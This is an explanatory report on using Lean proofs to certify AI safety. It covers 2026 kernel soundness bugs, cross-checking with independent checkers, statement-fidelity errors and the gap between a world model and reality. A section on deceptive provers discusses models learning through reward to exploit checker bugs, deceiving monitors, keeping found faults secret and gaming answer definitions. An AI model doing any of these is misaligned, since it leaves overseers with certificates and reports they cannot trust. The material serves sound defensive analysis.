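A hostile author can also exploit Lean's ability to run arbitrary code while it processes a file. The code can change what the word `theorem` does, write to the disk or tamper with the copy of Lean on the machine, so a green tick beside a theorem in an untrusted file is weak evidence that the theorem has been proved. The developers cannot simply remove this ability, because mathematicians use it to build their own notation.

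Comparator deals with this problem by checking the untrusted solution against a trusted "challenge" file, in which the user gives the statements to prove and puts `sorry` in place of each proof. It runs the solution in a sandbox and extracts the finished proofs as a data file that contains no executable code. It then confirms that the solution proves exactly the statements in the challenge and uses only permitted axioms, and passes the data file to the kernel. The user still has to trust the sandbox, the export program and the kernel, and must have written the right statements.

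### Searches for faults from March to September 2026

The usual way to demonstrate a soundness bug in a proof checker is to get it to accept a proof of False, Lean's name for a proposition that is never true, because every other statement follows from False. In March 2026, a search with Claude Opus 4.6 produced seven proofs of False in Rocq and two in nanoda, an independent Lean checker written in Rust, but none in Lean's official kernel. This was evidence that the kernel was sound, but a failed search for bugs, like a passed safety test, can't show that there are no problems, and newer models proved False in the kernel within four months.

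Patrick Hulin found the first of the summer's bugs with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lean (2026) released a fix on 22 July and played down the danger. To exploit the bug, an attacker needed to run code in the same process as the kernel, and an attacker who can do that has cruder ways to fake a proof. Comparator keeps such code out of the kernel's process, so its users were safe.

The next bug was more serious. The Collatz conjecture is that if you take any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" in Lean that contained no `sorry`. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old copy of nanoda.

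skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, a post on the forum Tildes, excerpts the Lean team's own account. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported it on 28 July, and the team pushed a repair an hour later. The kernel had skipped a check on certain nested inductive types. nanoda did make that check, but it had an unrelated fault of its own, and the disproof exploited both at once. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda fault, and its repair came a week before the report of the Lean bug, so only users with an old copy were exposed.

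Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence, but he could not rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, suggested that models strong enough to find such a bug had only just become available. If the model did read the report, publishing a fixed bug gives attackers a way to get invalid proofs past anyone who has not upgraded.

Lean (2026) warned that this time the bug worked against Comparator too, and urged anyone who might face malicious proofs to update nanoda as well as Lean.

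The release notes for August add more cases. Of the twelve kernel changes that Lean (2026) listed on 10 August, five repaired definite soundness bugs, including the two from July. Two of the five could get past comparator if it relied on Lean's kernel alone. Eleven days later Lean (2026) released further repairs, partly in response to exploits that OpenAI's internal models had generated. The main faults of the summer were these:

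| Release with the repair | Location of the fault | Finder | Effect on other checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July | Kernel, values of certain definitions | Patrick Hulin with GPT-5.6 Sol | Comparator safe |
| 28 July | Kernel, nested inductive types | Ramana Kumar with AI assistance | Comparator and lean4lean vulnerable, current nanoda safe |
| 10 August | Kernel, the levels into which Lean sorts types | Not named | Comparator vulnerable unless it also ran a checker such as nanoda |
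| 21 August | Kernel, reuse of earlier comparisons | OpenAI's internal models | nanoda caught both exploits |
| 21 August | Kernel, test for whether a term is a proposition | Not named; OpenAI's models generated an exploit | nanoda also accepted the false proof, lean4lean probably safe |
| 21 August | Runtime, memory management | Not named | nanoda safe, because it doesn't use Lean's runtime |

The August release also required a newer version of GMP, because older ones could give wrong results in rare cases.

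*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, published in September by the security company Trail of Bits, presents a few lines of code that Lean 4.33.1 wrongly accepted as a proof of the theorem. While trying out a code-review tool with GPT-5.6, the company's reviewers had found a fault in a Lean function that extracts part of a text string. For one extreme input, the function's logical definition and its compiled version gave different answers, and any statement can be proved from a contradiction.

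The kernel was not at fault. The false proof needed `native_decide`, which added a fourth axiom to Lean's three standard ones, so anyone who checked the proof's list of axioms would have been warned. The Lean team merged a repair for the memory error about three hours after the report and removed the remaining disagreement within five days. Lean (2026) listed the memory repair in the notes for a test version of 21 August, before the company published its account.

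Repairing faults this quickly is impressive for any software, but the speed of a repair doesn't show how long the fault had existed or whether anyone had already used it. A regulator who accepted a safety certificate on 1 July would have had to repeat the checks at least four times by the end of August. This is feasible if the regulator keeps the exported proof, because rechecking it takes little compute.

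### How much independent kernels add

The usual response to kernel bugs is to check proofs with more than one kernel. In June, slides by Lean named four: the official kernel, nanoda and nanobruijn in Rust, and lean4lean in Lean. By December, 36 checkers were taking part in the Lean Kernel Arena, a public collection for testing them against one another (Breitner, 2026, *Riemann con leche*).

If two checkers each wrongly accept one in a thousand proofs that contain accidental errors, and their faults are unrelated, both will accept about one such proof in a million. This estimate does not apply to a prover that searches for faults in the checkers, because it can combine a fault from each in a single proof, as the Collatz disproof did. Adding checkers still makes the attack harder, since one proof has to exploit all of them.

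Faults in different checkers are sometimes related. lean4lean shared the July bug because its code for inductive types was ported from the official code. In August, nanoda accepted the same false proof as the official kernel. Writing a checker in a different programming language protects against a memory error, but perhaps not against a mistake that two programmers are both likely to make.

A better defence is a checker with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem. Mario Carneiro began lean4lean partly for this reason, and found and fixed a soundness bug while verifying it. Verifying the whole checker has been a multi-year project. Breitner wanted something sooner, so on 30 July he asked Claude to build a version of nanoda that would justify each step in set theory as it ran. It could handle a large part of Mathlib, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow.

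A useful by-product of the attempt was a tool that rebuilds Lean's complicated inductive types from a few simple ones and proves that the rebuilt types behave the same way. This tool caught both exploits of the August comparison fault. Breitner then created con-leche, which doesn't need to justify each step because one general proof covers every theorem it accepts. That proof assumes only that set theory is sound, so it also addresses the worry that Lean's logic might be flawed.

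con-leche is built with Lean's own tools, so it presumably still depends on Lean's compiler and runtime, where two of the summer's faults were. nanoda is unverified but uses neither, so running both checkers guards against more faults than either does alone.

After the Collatz affair, Isabelle co-creator Lawrence Paulson asked why Lean's kernel does so much, in a post on his blog Machine Logic titled *Why is it all in the kernel?* He acknowledged that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too and that a severe new one could appear any day. HOL Light, a proof assistant with a much simpler logic, has a kernel of about 500 lines and builds features such as recursive functions outside it. A mistake in that outside code can make a proof fail but cannot make the kernel accept a false theorem. Lean's kernel handles inductive types itself, and several of the 2026 bugs were in that code.

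### The Riemann hypothesis: 17 million lines nobody has read

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, states that all zeros of the zeta function, apart from a well-understood family, have real part 1/2. The zeta function is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge published a four-page note and a Lean library of about 17 million lines.

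Levent Alpöge had worked on the proof with Claude for about six weeks and does not yet understand all of its arguments, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him admitting that he published "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". Almost all of the evidence that the proof is right therefore comes from checkers. Fermat's Last Theorem was a very different case because mathematicians had long accepted it, so a soundness bug in Claude's version would not have cast doubt on the theorem.

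The day after the announcement, the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the proof in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They applied four criteria that Buzzard had set out on his blog on 12 November, before anyone outside knew of this proof. The formal statement of the hypothesis must be correct, the library must compile, the code must prove that statement, and independent checkers must accept the proof. For the first criterion, they relied on Mathlib's existing definition, which experts in Lean and number theory had already examined.

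Andrew Sutherland of MIT published a log of the individual checks. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, had most of the results by the evening of 20 November:

| Check | What it could reveal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 files | Missing or broken proofs | No errors |
| List the axioms behind the five main theorems | Gaps, false assumptions or reliance on compiled code | Only Lean's three standard axioms |
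| Compare the Mathlib files with the official copies | Altered definitions | Identical, byte for byte |
| Run every file through Lean's kernel again | Code that bypassed the kernel during compilation | All accepted |
| Run lean4lean on every file | Faults in the official kernel | All accepted, five only after he raised a limit on the number of steps |
| Run nanoda on the exported proof | Faults in the official kernel or the runtime | Accepted after 28 minutes |
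| Run con-leche on the exported proof | Faults in the logic or in a kernel's code | Accepted after 3 minutes 15 seconds |
| Compare the statements with con-leche | A proof of some other statement | All five match |

One of the other four theorems extends the result to Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to the zeta function. It does not cover the broader classes of functions that mathematicians also include in the "generalized Riemann hypothesis".

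Alpöge's library uses Lean 4.33.1, which contains the fault Trail of Bits described. The list of axioms rules out exploiting that fault through `native_decide`, which would have added an entry. The timing also helps, since the July and August kernel repairs came before this version or with it, and con-leche, the only one of these checkers with a soundness proof, was new.

All the checks of the exported proof depend on the program that exported it. The second kernel run and lean4lean used the compiled files instead, so an error in the export program alone could not explain the result. Sutherland also used Claude Code to run his checks, so one Claude model helped to test another's work. This is less of a concern because dozens of people compiled the library themselves and obtained the same exported file, and Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

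The joint statement of 21 November lists the official kernel among the programs that had checked the exported proof. But according to a Russian news report, *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), Sutherland's log showed the official kernel run and the full comparator run still going on 22 November. Both accounts can be true, because other people were running the same checks on other machines. The official kernel uses only one processor thread, so it is much slower than nanoda or con-leche. The versions of con-leche and con-ron (a second checker with a soundness proof) that came with Lean 4.36 declined the proof because they didn't support one of its inductive types. They did not reject it, and the newer con-leche accepted it.

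Mathematicians do not yet accept a proof just because a computer has checked it. On 22 November the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance. Rubinstein has released a draft that explains the methods.

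One reason to trust the result, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, is that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be in another. The August case shows that shared bugs do happen. But a false proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have had to pass all four of the official kernel, nanoda, lean4lean and con-leche, whereas the Collatz disproof passed only two checkers, one of them out of date. A soundness bug therefore seems very unlikely to explain the result.

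### When the author of the proof wants to deceive

None of the 2026 exploits is known to have come from an AI system that decided on its own to cheat. People asked models to look for bugs, and the models found them. Breitner wrote in December that he had never seen an agent try to exploit a Lean bug without being told to, only publicity stunts made to look like that.

*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a post on the forum LessWrong, records a $256 wager between Max, who works in cybersecurity and formal methods, and Thomas, who writes and reviews Lean code at the Mathlib Initiative. Max bets that within a year somebody will publish an AI-written proof that passes comparator despite a subtle bug or a subtly wrong statement, and that experienced Lean programmers will need at least 48 hours to find out that it is flawed.

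Max argues that training could teach models to exploit soundness bugs, because developers reward models for proofs that Lean accepts and reinforcement learning often teaches models to cheat. A model that stumbled on a soundness bug would get the reward without proving anything, and training would make it more likely to use the bug again. He points out that OpenAI has not made clear whether its models found their bugs in a deliberate search or while cheating in training. If the developer also used other models as monitors, training could select for a prover able to deceive the monitors as well, and such a model could probably deceive people too.

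Thomas also expects more bugs and more cheating, but he doubts that an exploit could stay hidden from experts who are looking for it. A false proof must contain something abnormal to get past the kernel, and Lean gives investigators many ways to examine a proof. For example, writing out the faulty definition from the Collatz disproof as ordinary code produces an error before it reaches the kernel. The exported file contains no runnable code, so it can't be used to attack the people who inspect it. He worries most about a small exploit hidden in an enormous proof, now that models can write a hundred million lines.

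The Collatz disproof only weakly supports Thomas, because its conclusion was suspicious. Most mathematicians believe the conjecture, so everyone had reason to look for a trick, and according to the post every reviewer, including Claude, could tell that the disproof was cheating. A false safety certificate would have the conclusion its readers hoped for. Few people would volunteer to examine it, whereas dozens volunteered for the Riemann hypothesis within a day.

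A deceptive system would also keep any fault it found secret until it needed it, because repairs and updates remove only the faults that somebody reports. The bugs that researchers found in July and August are evidence that a capable model could have found them earlier and not reported them. More searching reduces the number of such faults, but nobody can tell how many remain.

Verified checkers improve this situation more than faster repairs do, because no prover, however capable, can exploit a fault that doesn't exist. The compiler, the runtime, the operating system and the hardware remain open to attack because the soundness proof does not cover them. Running several checkers on different machines reduces that risk, and the Riemann checks show that this is practical. con-leche needed about 50 gigabytes of memory and less than four minutes to check one of the longest proofs ever written.

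A cautious developer would therefore accept a certificate only if its proof had been exported, used only axioms from a fixed list, and passed both a verified checker and at least one unrelated checker. These checks would also be useful during training, because a proof that one checker accepts and another rejects would be an early sign that the model had learned to cheat. With these precautions in place, a deceptive prover would probably have more success exploiting a weakness in the statement, which every checker takes as given, than attacking the kernel.

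## Whether the formal statement says what was meant

A kernel establishes that a formal statement follows from the axioms. It cannot establish that this is the statement people wanted. Statement fidelity is the match between a formal statement and what its authors or users intended. Suppose a company wants a proof that its AI purchasing agent never spends more than a set limit, and an engineer writes:

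```
theorem within_limit (limit spent : ℕ) : limit - spent ≥ 0 := by
  exact Nat.zero_le _
```

This theorem is true whatever the agent does. ℕ stands for the natural numbers, which include no negative ones, and Lean's subtraction on them stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. The statement looks reasonable because in ordinary arithmetic the limit minus the amount spent is negative exactly when the agent has overspent. The proof has no gaps and needs no unusual axioms, and every kernel would accept it. If the engineer had written `spent ≤ limit`, the proof would have needed some facts about the agent.

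### Which Navier–Stokes problem OpenAI solved

A statement can also match an agreed text exactly and still miss what many people cared about. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For a fluid of constant density they are:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f,  ∇·u = 0

Here u is the velocity at each point, p the pressure, ν the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) and f an external force. The Clay Mathematics Institute's prize problem is whether a flow that starts smoothly can develop a singularity, a point where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. Charles Fefferman of Princeton wrote the official description, which offers four statements to prove:

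| Version | Space | External force | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Infinite | None | Every smooth start leads to a flow that stays smooth forever |
| B | Repeating | None | As A |
| C | Infinite | A smooth force is allowed | For some start and some force, no smooth flow lasts forever |
| D | Repeating | A smooth force is allowed | As C |

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced a proof of statements C and D. OpenAI was then in a dispute over credit with Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. An unreleased model, running as about 10,000 agents at once, found the proof in 88 hours, using about 130 billion output tokens. OpenAI had assigned some groups of agents to A and B and others to C and D. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to formalize the proof in Lean.

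A and C could both be true, because A is about fluids with no external force, while C allows one. In OpenAI's construction, the force is smooth and the fluid's energy stays finite, as the official description requires. But the result depends on the force, because the fluid starts at rest and would never move without it.

Fefferman was "thrilled that the problem was solved", according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* calls the problem solved as written, but distinguishes this from the version many experts imagine, which has no external force. Some mathematicians may therefore feel that the proof used a loophole. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) said that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that the institute would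 not hurry its own evaluation.

The force had been in the official text since 2000. Most experts left it out when they wrote the problem down because they assumed it didn't affect whether a singularity could form. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa saw that it might, and spent several years developing a method that relied on it. OpenAI's agents then solved the remaining difficulty of keeping the force smooth. Using the force was legitimate, since C was always an acceptable answer. But if experts could misjudge the importance of one term in a short public text for 25 years, people writing a safety specification could easily leave in a harmful clause because it looks harmless.

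A later result may settle the version without a force. On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a solution that Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* describes as stronger than OpenAI's. An unforced singularity in infinite space would refute A and also prove C, because C allows the force to be zero. Faisal (2026) reported the next day in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* that the pair's 79-page paper depends on a numerical calculation they had not yet released.

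### A Lean proof that differs from the paper

OpenAI published a written proof alongside the Lean one, and most mathematicians will learn the argument from the written version. In October a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge compared the two in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026). They found that the Lean code often places stronger conditions on the derivatives of functions than the corresponding results in the written proof, as in an estimate in Lemma 8.6. A Lean proof under the stricter conditions does not show that the result holds under the looser ones, so the written proof could contain an error that the Lean check would not detect.

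This probably doesn't cast doubt on the theorem. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs. OpenAI also promises only formalizations of the papers' "results" in its code repository, so the formal proofs could use different arguments from the papers.

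The mismatch would matter more for a safety certificate. A regulator would probably read a written safety case with a formal proof attached, and might assume that the proof covers the written argument. Someone would have to check that separately, because the kernel verifies only the formal proof.

### Faulty statements in Formal Conjectures

The Navier–Stokes problem came with an official text and a great deal of attention. Most formal statements get far less. When Moalla and colleagues ran h1 on open problems from Formal Conjectures, it sometimes returned a short disproof of a famous conjecture. In these cases, the Lean statement was wrong. The faults they listed include:

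| Problem | What the Lean version expressed | What its authors meant |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture | A claim that also covered spaces without the Hausdorff property | A claim about spaces with that property |
| Green 16 | One number is the answer for every N | The answer depends on N |
| Erdős 507 | Triangle areas can be negative, and corners can coincide | The smallest area of a triangle with three distinct corners |
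| Erdős 566 and 567 | A count of the edges of any suitable graph | A count of the vertices of a complete graph |
| Written on the Wall II, 100 | A quantity calculated from a graph's own connections | The same quantity for the graph with the opposite connections |

This version of the Poincaré conjecture is, roughly, that a smooth four-dimensional space with the same overall shape as a four-dimensional sphere must be such a sphere. Mathematicians normally assume that the space is Hausdorff, meaning that any two distinct points have neighbourhoods that do not overlap. A line with two copies of the point zero isn't Hausdorff, because every neighbourhood of one copy overlaps every neighbourhood of the other. The Lean version left the condition out, which allowed non-Hausdorff counterexamples. h1's disproof was valid but had no bearing on the real conjecture. A separate correction to the collection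 has since added the condition and a Lean counterexample to the old statement.

Another fault arises when a problem asks for an answer as well as a proof. A simplified version looks like this:

```
def answer : ℕ := sorry

theorem largest_size : maxSize = answer := by sorry
```

The prover is supposed to work out the number, but if it may fill in `answer` with any expression, it can define `answer` as `maxSize`, and the theorem then states that `maxSize` equals itself. Moalla and colleagues did not count such outputs as solutions. They fixed the answer in advance where they could, and dropped problems where doing so would have removed the mathematical question. A safety specification would have the same weakness if the AI system that wrote the proof could also edit a definition the specification used, such as that of a pathogen.

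Provers are much better at exposing statements that are too strong than statements that are too weak. Leaving out a necessary condition usually makes a statement too strong, and therefore false, so a capable prover may find a counterexample. A statement that is too weak, such as the spending theorem, can be proved, often easily, and the result looks like success. Weak specifications also matter most for safety, because they allow an unsafe system to be certified, whereas the harm from an overly strong one is that a safe system is delayed. An unexpectedly short proof is a useful warning that a statement is too weak, but a weak statement about a complicated system could still need a long proof.

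### How often translations go wrong

Autoformalization makes it more important to check that formal statements say what was meant, because AI systems can now write them faster than people can read them. Jiang and colleagues treat autoformalization as a specification task rather than a change of notation. A program can count how many translations Lean accepts, but it can't count how many preserve the meaning of the original statement.

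Measuring the real error rate therefore requires judging whether each formal statement means the same thing as the informal one. People do this slowly, and trained models make mistakes. One such model, FormalAlign, scores how well the two statements match. Jiang and colleagues think its score could reduce the work of review but does not establish that the statements are equivalent. Evaluations of different systems also use different tasks and judges, so a single error rate for autoformalization would mean little.

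Results from provers give partial figures for how often formal statements are wrong. Logical Intelligence's Aleph found counterexamples to 15 of the 672 statements in PutnamBench, or about 2.2%. This is best read as a minimum, because it omits statements that were true but didn't match the original problem. People wrote these statements for well-known problems, and other teams had been using them for some time. By contrast, about three-quarters of Leanstral's alarms about real code were false, though that figure probably overstates how often its guessed properties were wrong. The faults h1 found in Formal Conjectures don't give an error rate, because it found them while attempting proofs, not by checking a random sample.

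Even the lowest figure would be serious for a large specification. If each of 100 definitions had an independent 2% chance of being wrong, the chance that all were right would be only about 13%. This is only an illustration, because definitions written by one team probably share mistakes and some errors would be harmless. But a safety argument fails if one important definition is wrong, so it might not tolerate an error rate that is acceptable in a benchmark.

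### Ways to check a statement

In back-translation, one AI model turns the formal statement into ordinary language without seeing the original, and a person or another model compares the translation with the original. This should catch a swapped graph or a missing condition. It might not catch the spending error, because a model could easily translate the theorem as "the limit minus the amount spent is never negative", which sounds like what the engineer wanted. Hansen's team instead gave ChatGPT both the Navier–Stokes paper and the Lean code and asked it to look for places where they differed. It raised the same concern about Lemma 8.6 that the team had. A model asked to look for faults may report some that do not exist, but a person can check each one.

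A more mechanical method is to prove consequences that ought to hold if the statement is right, and to check that cases which ought to fail do fail. For example, an agent with a limit of 3 that has spent 5 should break the spending rule, but it passes, which exposes the mistake in seconds. Mathlib's central definitions get a lot of this testing as a by-product, because thousands of later theorems depend on them and a wrong definition would soon give odd results. A definition of harm written for one safety case would not have been tested in this way.

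Two teams can also formalize the same requirement separately and compare the results. The 2025 Putnam problems exist in two Lean versions, one from PutnamBench and one from the developers of Numina. It is useful to compare the definitions, for example by proving that both versions of "overspending" cover the same cases. As with lf-lean, proving the two statements equivalent would not be enough, because any two true statements are equivalent. The teams may still share an assumption, as mathematicians did about the force in the Navier–Stokes equations.

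All of these methods reduce the work of human review, but they do not replace it. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, proposes that people check only the statement, its definitions and its assumptions, and let the kernel check the proof. He regards this as far less work than checking a proof by hand, and for the largest proofs he is clearly right. Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, but anyone who knows some Lean can read the theorem's one-line statement.

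He also warns that a wrong statement with a valid proof is worse than no proof. A commenter on Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) writes that "unless you know lean, you don't know what you have formalized". Another commenter, asked how certain the Navier–Stokes result was, thought a wrongly coded statement was more likely than a bug in Lean.

The saving also depends on how much of the statement's meaning is in its definitions. Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated using only whole numbers and powers. The Navier–Stokes statement uses smoothness, finite energy and a solution to a system of equations, each of which depends on further definitions. For a general-purpose AI system, the definitions would include much of the world model, so the part people have to read could be very long.

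### From theorems to "no serious harm"

Mathematicians share definitions that predate any particular proof, and a wrong statement of a famous problem has many potential readers who would recognise the mistake. "No serious harm" has no agreed definition and no comparable group of readers. A first attempt to formalize it might be:

P(serious harm | the system runs) − P(serious harm | the system does not run) ≤ ε

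Every part of this formula requires a decision. Someone has to list the harms that count and set the threshold for serious harm. The probabilities need a time limit, and a rule that covers one year would miss harm that appears after ten. Because the formula compares the outcome with a world where the system does not run, a developer would be able to ignore harm that a competitor would have caused anyway. The formula also adds up harm across everyone, so a system that protects many people by exposing a few to great danger would pass.

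The DNA-synthesis machine has similar problems on a smaller scale. A sequence from a dangerous virus may help one laboratory make a vaccine and another make the virus. A machine that refuses every order satisfies a rule that only forbids dangerous output. Designers must therefore also require the machine to be useful, and decide how much risk a given amount of usefulness justifies.

Miranda is more optimistic about what people can formalize. He sees no reason in principle why a sufficiently rich formal language couldn't express values, relationships and even love. He may be right, but people could write down a definition of harm and still not agree on it. The Navier–Stokes equations were in a formal language from the beginning, and experts still disagreed about which version mattered. Miranda himself suspects that knowing what we want is the part we may be unable to hand over to machines.

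One way around this would be to use a neural network to represent the concept of harm, which Dalrymple and colleagues allow at one of their middle levels of specification. The verifier could then prove that the network never rates the system's behaviour as harmful. But people would again have to test whether the network's ratings match their own, and a system that searched hard enough might find harmful actions that the network rates as safe.

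### Narrower rules, AI critics and public review

The response used most in practice is to specify something narrower than harm. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, suggests proving that a set of security policies is consistent and achieves its purpose under stated assumptions. Another of his examples is the maximum liability of a smart contract, a program that holds money and pays it out automatically. The rule could be that no sequence of transactions makes the contract pay out more than a stated sum. Engineers and lawyers could agree on what this rule means. Cook thinks such problems are easier than formalizing mathematical research and that their value is easier to measure.

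Companies already verify narrow properties of their software. Miranda notes that Amazon's cloud business uses Lean to verify Cedar, its language for access rules. A commenter on Cook's article says Google and Amazon have done similar work for well over a decade, much of it in the specification language TLA+. Cheaper proofs would let many more organisations do the same. But narrow guarantees do not add up to a broad one. A contract with limited liability can still be part of a fraud, and an AI system that respects every access rule can still give dangerous advice to someone entitled to ask for it. lean-zip is a small-scale example, with a fault just outside what anyone had chosen to specify.

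Dalrymple and colleagues also hoped that AI would draft specifications and attack them. AI systems now do both, but mainly for mathematics and code. Leanstral and Lean Squad draft properties of existing programs, and h1's disproofs amount to successful attacks on faulty statements. These attacks work because Lean can confirm a counterexample. To attack a specification of harm, an AI would have to find an action that satisfies every rule but that people would still consider harmful, and only people could confirm that it had found one. An AI critic could still save them a lot of time by finding candidates. Using a different model from the one that drafted the specification would be safer, because a model that left a gap on purpose would be unlikely to report it.

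Review by the people a system would affect has been tried least. In the program-verification experiments, every specification came from a benchmark, the developers or an AI system. The nearest example in mathematics is the Clay Institute's slow evaluation, which relies on experts who can read the statement themselves. Most people affected by an AI system cannot read Lean, so they would have to review a version in ordinary language. Their approval would apply to the formal specification only if someone had checked that the two versions match. The Navier–Stokes paper shows that even a leading AI developer can publish a text and a formal proof that differ.

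## Guarantees about neural networks and the physical world

Even if a formal statement correctly expresses what its users meant and several checkers accept the proof, the guarantee is about a mathematical model, whereas people want to know what the real system will do. Making proofs easier to find doesn't make the model more accurate. It also helps less than one might expect when the proof is about the AI system itself, because the desired property of a large neural network may have no short proof.

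### From modelled risk to real risk

Total variation distance measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any single event. Let d be this distance between the real distribution over outcomes and the one in the world model. Harm is one of the events, so:

P_real(harm) ≤ P_model(harm) + d

A proof can establish the first term on the right, but only evidence about the world can establish d.

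Suppose a prover shows that the modelled risk of a serious accident is at most one in a million, and engineers know only that the model's error, d, is below 1%. They can then guarantee only that the real risk is below 1.0001%. Proving that the modelled risk is zero would improve this guarantee by only 0.0001 percentage points. To guarantee a real risk near one in a million, the engineers would need to show that d is about that small too, which takes a lot of test data. If the system ran three million times without an accident, they could be about 95% confident that the risk is below one in a million under conditions like those of the tests, and they would hardly need the proof.

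The bound can be too pessimistic because d covers every event. A model that badly mispredicts rainfall may still correctly predict whether a bridge will stand. Bounding the model's error about harm would be enough, but serious accidents are rare and provide little data.

The model's errors accumulate, so keeping d below 1% for a thousand steps requires an error of at most about one in 100,000 at each step.

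A capable planner can make the error larger. Suppose a thousand plans each have a real risk of 1%, and the model's estimates scatter around that figure. An AI system that picks the plan with the lowest estimate will pick one that looks far safer than it is. Changes in people's behaviour can also cause errors. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that human drivers might become more aggressive around self-driving cars as they get used to them, which would make a safety record of a million miles less reliable as evidence. They advise developers to assume that conditions will shift, since powerful AI will create new situations.

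The definition of guaranteed-safe AI requires the world model to include every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, to overestimate the range of possible outcomes. For example, a model of a drone could allow any wind up to 60 km/h instead of assigning probabilities to wind speeds. If real conditions stay within the modelled range, the real risk is no higher than in the worst modelled case, and nothing has to be added for the difference between the model and reality. Automated theorem proving helps here, because proving something for a wider range of conditions takes more work. But a model that allows any human reaction includes reactions that lead to disaster, so no useful bound on the risk is true.

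### Missing proofs for drones and DNA synthesizers

In 2024 Andrew Dickson argued that formal verification would not give strong guarantees against the major AI threats in the near term. DNA synthesizers come with no proof that they can't make smallpox, and drones come with no proof that they won't crash. Such proofs would be worth a lot of money, so Dickson reasoned that if they were remotely practical, several would already exist.

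In one of his cases, a success for formal verification, engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory verified software on the craft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The proof covered faults in the program, not the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributed only about a fifth of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the chance of failure from about 50% to about 40%.

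The gap is wider in biology. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one cell, which the researchers chose for its simplicity. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and Dickson thought that predicting the harm from a new virus would require simulating a whole body for years. Nobody has the starting data for such a simulation either. A scan of about one-millionth of a human brain took 1.4 petabytes.

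Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the original paper on guaranteed-safe AI, replied that a safe synthesizer doesn't need such a simulation, because it could refuse every sequence that lacks a digital signature from an approving body. The property to prove would then concern cryptography and tamper-resistant hardware. This answers the objection about complexity well, but the proof would guarantee only that the machine follows the approved list, including any mistakes the approving body made.

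Developments since 2024 weaken Dickson's inference from missing proofs, but only for software. In 2024, verified versions of common software were also valuable and scarce, mainly because the proofs took so much expert labour. AI has now supplied that labour for a compression library and much else, but the major AI-written proofs of 2025 and 2026, from lean-zip to the Riemann hypothesis, concern software and mathematics. If labour had been the main obstacle to a verified synthesizer, someone might have made a serious attempt by now. Hardware takes time to build, though, so the lack of an attempt in two years is only moderate evidence for Dickson's view.

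Omohundro also pointed to bridges, which engineers make reliable by following design rules. Lean could check that a design follows the rules, and anyone could repeat the check. Another participant objected that the rules work because the people using them want the bridge to stand, and that a designer who wanted it to collapse could probably follow them all. Omohundro agreed that current engineering practice would not withstand powerful adversaries. The h1 prover has since supported the objection by disproving faulty statements in Formal Conjectures without being asked to look for gaps.

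The discussion then turned to physics. Omohundro argued that physicists have complete equations for everything at everyday energies, and that a proof can use the equations without simulating them. Take a weight of mass m on a spring of stiffness k, at distance x from its resting point:

m·x″ = −k·x

A weight on a frictionless spring has energy E = ½mv² + ½kx², where m is its mass, v its speed, k the spring's stiffness and x the weight's distance from its resting point. Because this energy never changes, a few lines of algebra prove that the weight will never be further than √(2E/k) from that point. Critics doubted that a brain or a neural network has a law this simple. They also noted that engineers get from fundamental physics to the behavior of real materials through many local approximations, which they check by experiment.

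Each approximation adds to d, and an attacker can exploit it. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses the same memory cells so often that neighbouring bits flip, which cannot happen in the usual digital model of a chip. The fault in the runtime that lean-zip depends on was a similar case within software.

The closest thing to a counterexample is ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system that researchers partly verified in 2015. Their model assumed that planes respond correctly to instructions and have no mechanical problems, and they used simulation to analyse many of the issues that the formal work uncovered. The verification shows that proofs about physical systems can be useful when the geometry is simple and the assumptions fit in a few lines.

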